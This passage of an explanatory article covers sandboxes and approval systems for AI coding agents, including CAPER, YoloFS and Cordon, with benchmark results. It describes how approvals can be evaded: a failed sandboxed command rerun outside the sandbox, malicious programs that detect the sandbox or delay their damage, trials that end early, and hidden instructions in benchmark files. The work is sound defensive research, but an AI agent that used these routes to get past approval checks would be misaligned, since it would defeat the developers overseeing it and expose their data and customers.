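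In the open condition, the agent had administrator rights, full network access and permission to change any file. The middle condition took away only the administrator rights. The strictest one imposed limits of three types:

- **Network:** all traffic went through a proxy that allowed 205 domains. The researchers adapted this list from the default for Claude Code's cloud sessions and added no domains to suit particular tasks.
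- **Files:** the agent could write only to the project, temporary folders and the folders that its harness needs. It could still read files elsewhere.
- **Privileges:** the agent worked as an ordinary user and had no way to become an administrator.

Every model solved fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest condition. The table shows six of the 12 models, with costs for one attempt at all 89 tasks.

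| Model | Tasks solved, open | Tasks solved, strictest | Cost, open | Cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | $46 | $59 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | $46 | $123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | $215 | $290 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | $114 | $138 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | $25 | $37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | $13 | $15 |

Success rates fell by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 and by up to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5 kept most of its success rate, but its cost rose the most, by 167%. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose the least, by 16%, but its success rate fell by 18 points.

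Most of the drop came from removing administrator rights. Averaged over the 12 models, success fell from about 74% in the open condition to 61% without those rights, then to 59% with network and file limits added. The small second drop is encouraging for egress rules, although the study didn't test the network list alone. Many tasks also assume the agent can install software for the whole machine, which a web shop rarely needs.

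Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest condition. Six required writing to a protected folder, and the seventh needed a file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets that wasn't on the list of allowed sites. The researchers showed that the other 82 tasks could be solved within the rules. In 50 of them, the benchmark's own solution still worked, and the models' success rate hardly changed (73.8% to 71.8%). In the remaining 32, the usual method failed and the agent had to find another, such as building a tool inside the project folder. The success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

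The agents had no advance notice of the limits and encountered them only as ordinary error messages. Claude Code gives its agent the name of a blocked host, so that agent might waste less effort. The study also measures only how much the restrictions hinder the agents, not how much harm they prevent.

### Broken tools and upkeep

Some common developer tools fail inside a sandbox even when the developer has allowed everything they need. According to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide, Docker is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. On a Mac, Terraform and GitHub's command-line tool may be unable to verify secure connections. Most database drivers ignore the proxy and try to connect directly, so they can't reach even an allowed database. This would probably have prevented an agent in the sandbox from changing the structure of a remote production database, but it would also have blocked legitimate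 work on that database.

Programs written for Node, such as the shop, can have the same problem. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, users of Codex's cloud version report that their tests couldn't reach hosts they had put on the list. One reply explains that Node's built-in function for web requests uses the proxy only if configured to. If the shop's mail library had ignored the proxy, the notices would have failed even with the provider on the list. Customers would have been spared the notices, but the developer would have seen a confusing network error instead of a prompt about the mail provider.

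Someone also has to maintain the list of allowed domains. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error, and offers a ready-made list of common ones. Such a list covers only part of what a particular project needs. The benchmark solutions in *Permission Denied* used 30 outside domains, and the 205-domain list contained only nine of them. The same material was usually available from an allowed site, but the agent had to find it. A developer in a hurry may prefer to allow every domain, which removes the protection.

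When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code may propose running it again outside. In manual mode, the developer gets a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)", while in auto mode the classifier decides. Either way, the decision is much the same as before, and it is based only on the text of the command and an error message. The error may be unrelated to the danger. On Linux, for example, a sandboxed server can't connect directly to a database server running elsewhere on the same laptop. If the shop's database ran that way, `npm start` would fail before it sent any mail, and running it outside the sandbox would look like a routine fix.

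Under her old allow rule, the developer wouldn't see that prompt, because a rule that matches a command also approves rerunning it without the sandbox. The server would start with full network access, read the key from `.env`, and send all 4,200 notices. She can prevent this by turning on strict sandbox mode, in which Claude Code doesn't rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox. She would then have to get the database working inside the sandbox or start the shop herself.

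## Running a command in isolation before approving it

When a sandbox stops the shop's server from reaching the mail provider, the failed connection shows the developer that `npm start` leads to an attempt to contact it, which she could not have learned from reading the command. Some researchers have built approval systems around this idea. These systems first run the command somewhere its changes can be undone, and the approval decision is then based on what it did.

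*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two projects. In each, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program follows recipes in a file called a Makefile. In one project, the "clean" recipe deletes only the `build` folder, which the next compile recreates. In the other, it deletes the source code and the Git history. An approver who reads only the command sees the same text in both cases and has no reason to treat them differently.

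A careful reviewer could read the Makefile, but it may call a script that calls another script or a compiled program that nobody can easily read. A trial run avoids this work by computing `run(code, settings, environment, data, remote, time)` directly, using the project's actual code, settings and data.

### How CAPER decides

Wu and colleagues call their system CAPER, for "consequence-aware permission". The agent works in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. CAPER handles each shell command in five steps:

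1. It takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network off and a time limit, and records what the command and all the processes it starts ask the operating system to do. It holds back the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recording into a short effects report. The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections and printed output. For output and connections, it also names the process responsible and the files that process had read beforehand. It always includes reads of `.env` files and other places where people keep credentials.
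4. A language model receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. If the model allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer way.

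In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and whose name suggests a routine dependency check. According to the report, the script had read `.env`, printed a little text and tried to connect to the network, but had changed no files. The approver blocked it because checking dependencies requires neither the project's credentials nor an outside connection.

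The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw recording. The sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The model took about three seconds to decide, with or without a report.

### How much harm the report prevents

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. The first comes from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts an agent in a realistic software project and gives it a reasonable request that it could easily carry out in a harmful way. In some tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in a file. In others, the agent can choose between a safe method and a risky shortcut, or the project contains a warning that the agent finds only if it looks, such as a sign that a database is the production one. Fixed rules check the agent's commands and the resulting changes for harm, and a language model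 checks for harm that the rules miss. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell.

The second set, YoloFS-Ext, is built from 13 small projects by Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool, for example to deploy a website. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code may be in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, in which the tool does only its job. The twins show whether an approver recognizes harm or just blocks many commands.

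All the runs below used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made the decisions for both CAPER and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. The table also includes a version of CAPER that replaces that classifier inside Claude Code.

| System | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
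| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because they share the same harness, agent and approver model. Replacing the classifier with CAPER cut the share of tasks ending in harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine-tenths on YoloFS-Ext. The drop on YoloFS-Ext is so large partly because the team designed it around harm that isn't visible in the command's text. SABER covers a wider range of hazards, so it is probably a better guide to how CAPER would perform in practice.

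CAPER also lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. It blocked almost a quarter of all commands, and the agent more often declined a task or stopped to ask the user. Every SABER task contains a hazard, so CAPER would presumably block a smaller share of commands in ordinary work.

Wu and colleagues changed SABER's rules before scoring because some rules counted harmless commands as harmful. For example, searching a file for the word "scp" could count as running the program `scp`, which copies files to other machines. Under the original rules, the harm rate was 9.0% with CAPER and 16.0% with auto mode, so the change does not explain CAPER's advantage.

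### Predicting effects instead of observing them

A capable model might be able to predict what the scripts would do by reading them, which would make the trial run unnecessary. Wu and colleagues tested this on YoloFS-Ext by having GPT-5.6 Luna read the command, follow its file references up to three levels deep, and predict the effects. The approver then received this prediction instead of the report.

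| What the approver had besides the conversation and command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions reduced harm at least as well as observations, since the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks. But they did not reduce the number of harmless twins blocked. The approver blocked every twin with a compiled tool, which the predicting model could not read, and about half of the twins with readable scripts. Overall, it blocked six out of ten harmless commands, which few developers would accept.

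The approver still has to recognize harm described in the report. With a weaker model as approver, adding the report cut the share of harmless twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model had probably been blocking many commands without a specific reason, and the report seems to have led it to approve more of the harmless commands and some of the harmful ones too.

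Showing the content of the changes also reduces harm. When the team removed the diffs of small text files from the report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%, almost entirely in tasks where the tool overwrote a file. A list of files makes a deletion obvious but shows an overwritten file only as a change in size.

### YoloFS and the agent's own judgment

Zhong and colleagues leave the decision to the agent and the user instead of a separate approver. Their file system, YoloFS, stores every change the agent's commands make to the disk in a separate area. The agent can read and modify its changed files as usual, but the original files stay the same.

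After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists for the agent what the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can commit or discard them. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS can also pause a program that tries to open a protected file and ask the user whether to allow it.

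Zhong and colleagues tried this with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which a routine command had hidden destructive effects. In eight tasks, the agent noticed the damage and undid it without being told to look for any. One command meant to check code style deleted two files, which the agent found unusual for such a tool. In the other three tasks, the agent assumed the damage was part of the task. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to review, so the real files were intact in all 11 tasks. Without YoloFS, Claude Code avoided the harm in only one task.

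YoloFS did much worse in the CAPER comparison, where 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. Harm occurred in only three of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something, but in 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing.

The two results differ mostly because the studies scored them differently. Wu and colleagues judged the files as the agent left them, before any user reviewed them, while Zhong and colleagues counted a change as prevented if the user could still reject it. The agent corrected itself in 73% of the tasks in the first test and used the undo function in 65% of the runs in the second. A different model, or chance in a set of only 11 tasks, could easily explain that gap.

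Which score is more realistic depends on whether users read the list at the end. Reviewing one list per session is much less work than answering dozens of prompts, and a deleted source folder should stand out. But a long session may add hundreds of legitimate changes to the list, and neither team tested how well real users would spot a harmful one.

On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than without approval (21.2% against 19.7%), a difference well within chance. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a credential once a program has sent it. Similarly, YoloFS would hold back any changes to the shop's database file, but the server would send the 4,200 email notices immediately, and discarding the file changes later would not recall them.

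### Dry runs

Some programs can do a *dry run*, which shows what a command would do without doing it. Terraform's `plan` command is an example. If Grigorev had asked for a plan of the `destroy` command after the old state file arrived, the plan would have listed the live database. Terraform can also save a plan and later carry out exactly that plan. It won't run the plan if the state has changed since, so an old approval can't apply to a new situation.

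A program has a dry-run option only if its developers wrote one. The standard `find` command, for example, can delete every file whose name matches a pattern, but it has no dry run. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues) presents a tool that adds one to almost any Linux command. If a user types `try` before a command, the command runs normally except that its file changes go to a temporary layer. The user then gets a list of the changes and can apply all, some or none of them.

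An older tool, `maybe`, intercepts a program's attempts to change files and reports success to the program without changing anything (Kitt, 2016, *maybe(1)*). It then lists the attempts and offers to run the command again for real. A program that needs to read back a file it has written could fail under `maybe`, because the file was never created, but would find the file under `try`. With `try`, the user can apply the changes from the run she has just inspected, while with `maybe` she approves a new run.

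The shop's `MAIL_MODE=screen` setting is also a dry run. It would have shown the developer all 4,200 mails, but she would have had to ask for it. This kind of dry run also works only if every part of the program follows the setting. If someone later added a second way to send mail and forgot to check `MAIL_MODE`, the dry run would send real messages.

### A sent message cannot be rolled back

CAPER can restore the container's files, but it can't undo a network request or a write to a remote service. A trial run of a program that might send mail therefore has to block the network or fake it. Even local rollback is rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back changes.

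Most of the systems block network access during the trial run. CAPER turns the network off, and `try` has an option to do the same. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes requests in ordinary language, gives the trial a separate, empty network.

Faking the network means answering the program's requests without passing them on. *AuthorityLens* (2026) uses this method in a test task where an agent submits a message to a local program that captures mail. The test checks the recipient, subject and text, and requires that nothing reach the public network. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for CAPER, in which a proxy records each request and returns a placeholder answer.

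The choice greatly affects what an approver would learn about the shop. The table is a prediction based on CAPER's design. It assumes the container holds the shop's files, including `.env`, and a database with the 4,200 notices.

| Part of the report | Network off | Network faked |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | `node` read `.env` | The same |
| Connections | `node` tried to look up an internet address and failed | `node` sent 4,200 requests to the mail provider |
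| Output | The shop is running, perhaps with error messages | The shop is running |
| File changes | Perhaps a record of failed notices | Perhaps 4,200 notices marked as sent |

With the network off, the report might not even include the mail provider's name. A program has to look up a host's address before it can connect to the host by name, and that lookup fails too. For the dependency script, the report listed only connection attempts on port 53, which programs use for such lookups. The approver could still block the script because it had no good reason to use the network. But a web shop has good reasons to read `.env` and connect to something when it starts, so an approver might well allow `npm start` on the same evidence.

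Even this limited report would show that the command tries to reach the provider on the developer's laptop but not on her colleague's, although the diff and command are the same. It would also distinguish this start from the hundreds of harmless ones before it.

A faked network would make the decision easy, because anyone who had asked for a new notice on a web page would stop on seeing 4,200 requests to a mail provider. But someone has to build the fake network. Mail providers use encrypted connections, so the shop's software would have to trust the proxy's certificate, and the placeholder response would have to resemble a real one closely enough for the software to continue.

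The tests provide less evidence about outbound effects than about damage to files, which is the only harm in YoloFS-Ext. On SABER's tasks about outbound connections, 5.8% ended in harm with CAPER, compared with 9.6% without approval and 19.2% with auto mode. These percentages are consistent with a total of 52 scored tasks, so CAPER and no approval would differ by only two tasks. The evidence is stronger for tasks about leaked information, where CAPER cut harm from 27.2% to 4.3%. Hu and colleagues simulate SABER's network services, so no outside service received anything in these tests.

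### Programs that keep running or stop early

Unlike `make`, which exits when it finishes, `npm start` launches a server that runs until someone stops it. CAPER's time limit would end the trial at an arbitrary point, and the report would list the command as timed out. If the shop checked its queue only once every ten minutes, the trial could easily end before the first check and show no sign of any mail. CAPER's approver is instructed not to treat missing network activity as proof of safety, but it would have little other evidence to use.

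The agent also needs the server to keep running, for example to look at a page. If the trial ends by stopping the server, the agent has to start it again, and an approval based on the first start would cover a second one that nobody has observed. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) pauses any background process that outlives its command until the system has decided, but stops tracing when the command exits. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SABER's containers don't fully reproduce long-running services, so CAPER's results on SABER are weak evidence about servers.

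A program may also quit at the first failed connection. Suppose the shop contacted its payment service first and quit if it got no answer. The trial would end there, and the report would contain one failed connection, unrelated to mail. An approver could reasonably decide that the shop needed the network and let it run again with full access. The second run would connect to the payment service, reach the queue and send the notices.

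*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that holds back a command's file changes until the command finishes, and checks each network request before sending it. The check depends on what the command has read so far and who may receive that information. If the rules don't allow a request, the shell doesn't send it and reports the destination. The agent can then ask the user to approve only that destination for another attempt.

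In the shop example, the developer might first approve the payment service. If someone had labelled the customer data as confidential, the next run would stop at the mail provider and require separate approval. Without that label, the rules might let the emails through.

Kim and colleagues also compared their shell with a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe. On Terminal-Bench, the agent needed 22.5 times fewer approvals per completed task with the shell, but it completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks.

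### When the second run differs

CAPER keeps the file changes from the trial run, so the program doesn't have to run again to make them. This doesn't work for email, because the trial sent nothing. To send the emails, the developer has to run the program again with a real connection, and by then its inputs may have changed. The trial might find three notices in the queue, but if a popular product comes back into stock before the real run, the server might send several hundred.

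A trial can also start from different settings than a normal run. Kim and colleagues' shell clears the environment variables that a command would normally inherit. If a developer had set `MAIL_MODE=screen` in her shell's profile file instead of `.env`, the trial would run without that setting and try to send real mail. This would be a false alarm, because a normal run would only print the notices. If the profile turned on real mail and the default were to print, the trial would look safe, but a normal run would send the mail.

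The trial may even change the result of the next run. If a fake provider accepts every message, the shop may mark all 4,200 notices as sent. If that false record stays in the database, the next run will find nothing to send. Restoring the snapshot after a trial with a faked network is therefore safer, even if the approver is satisfied.

Wu and colleagues mention that a malicious program could cause the problem deliberately, by detecting that it was in a sandbox or by waiting until a later run to do damage. Neither of their benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER in this way.

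### Holding messages until someone approves them

A system can avoid a second run by keeping the messages from the first. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outward actions in an *effect outbox*, where each action waits with its destination and content until the system has checked the task as a whole. If the check succeeds, the system releases the approved actions. Otherwise it cancels them. Each action carries an identifier so that a crash during the release doesn't cause the action to be repeated.

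The team tested this on 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful action. All 45 did so without protection, while the outbox system intercepted every harmful action before it happened. But the outbox holds actions that the agent requests through a tool, such as posting a chat message. For shell commands, the prototype blocks the network by default or lets the command reach a list of allowed hosts through a proxy. The shop's emails come from inside a shell command, so they would probably either fail or be sent without being held.

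A mail server on the developer's laptop could act as the shop's outbox. Like the stand-in server described earlier, it would accept all 4,200 notices without delivering them. The developer could then read a few and either delete the whole batch or forward it to the real provider. She would be approving the actual messages, so it wouldn't matter whether another run produced the same ones.

Holding an email works because the shop can continue as soon as a server has accepted the message. Holding a payment is harder because the shop can't confirm the order until the bank has accepted the card.
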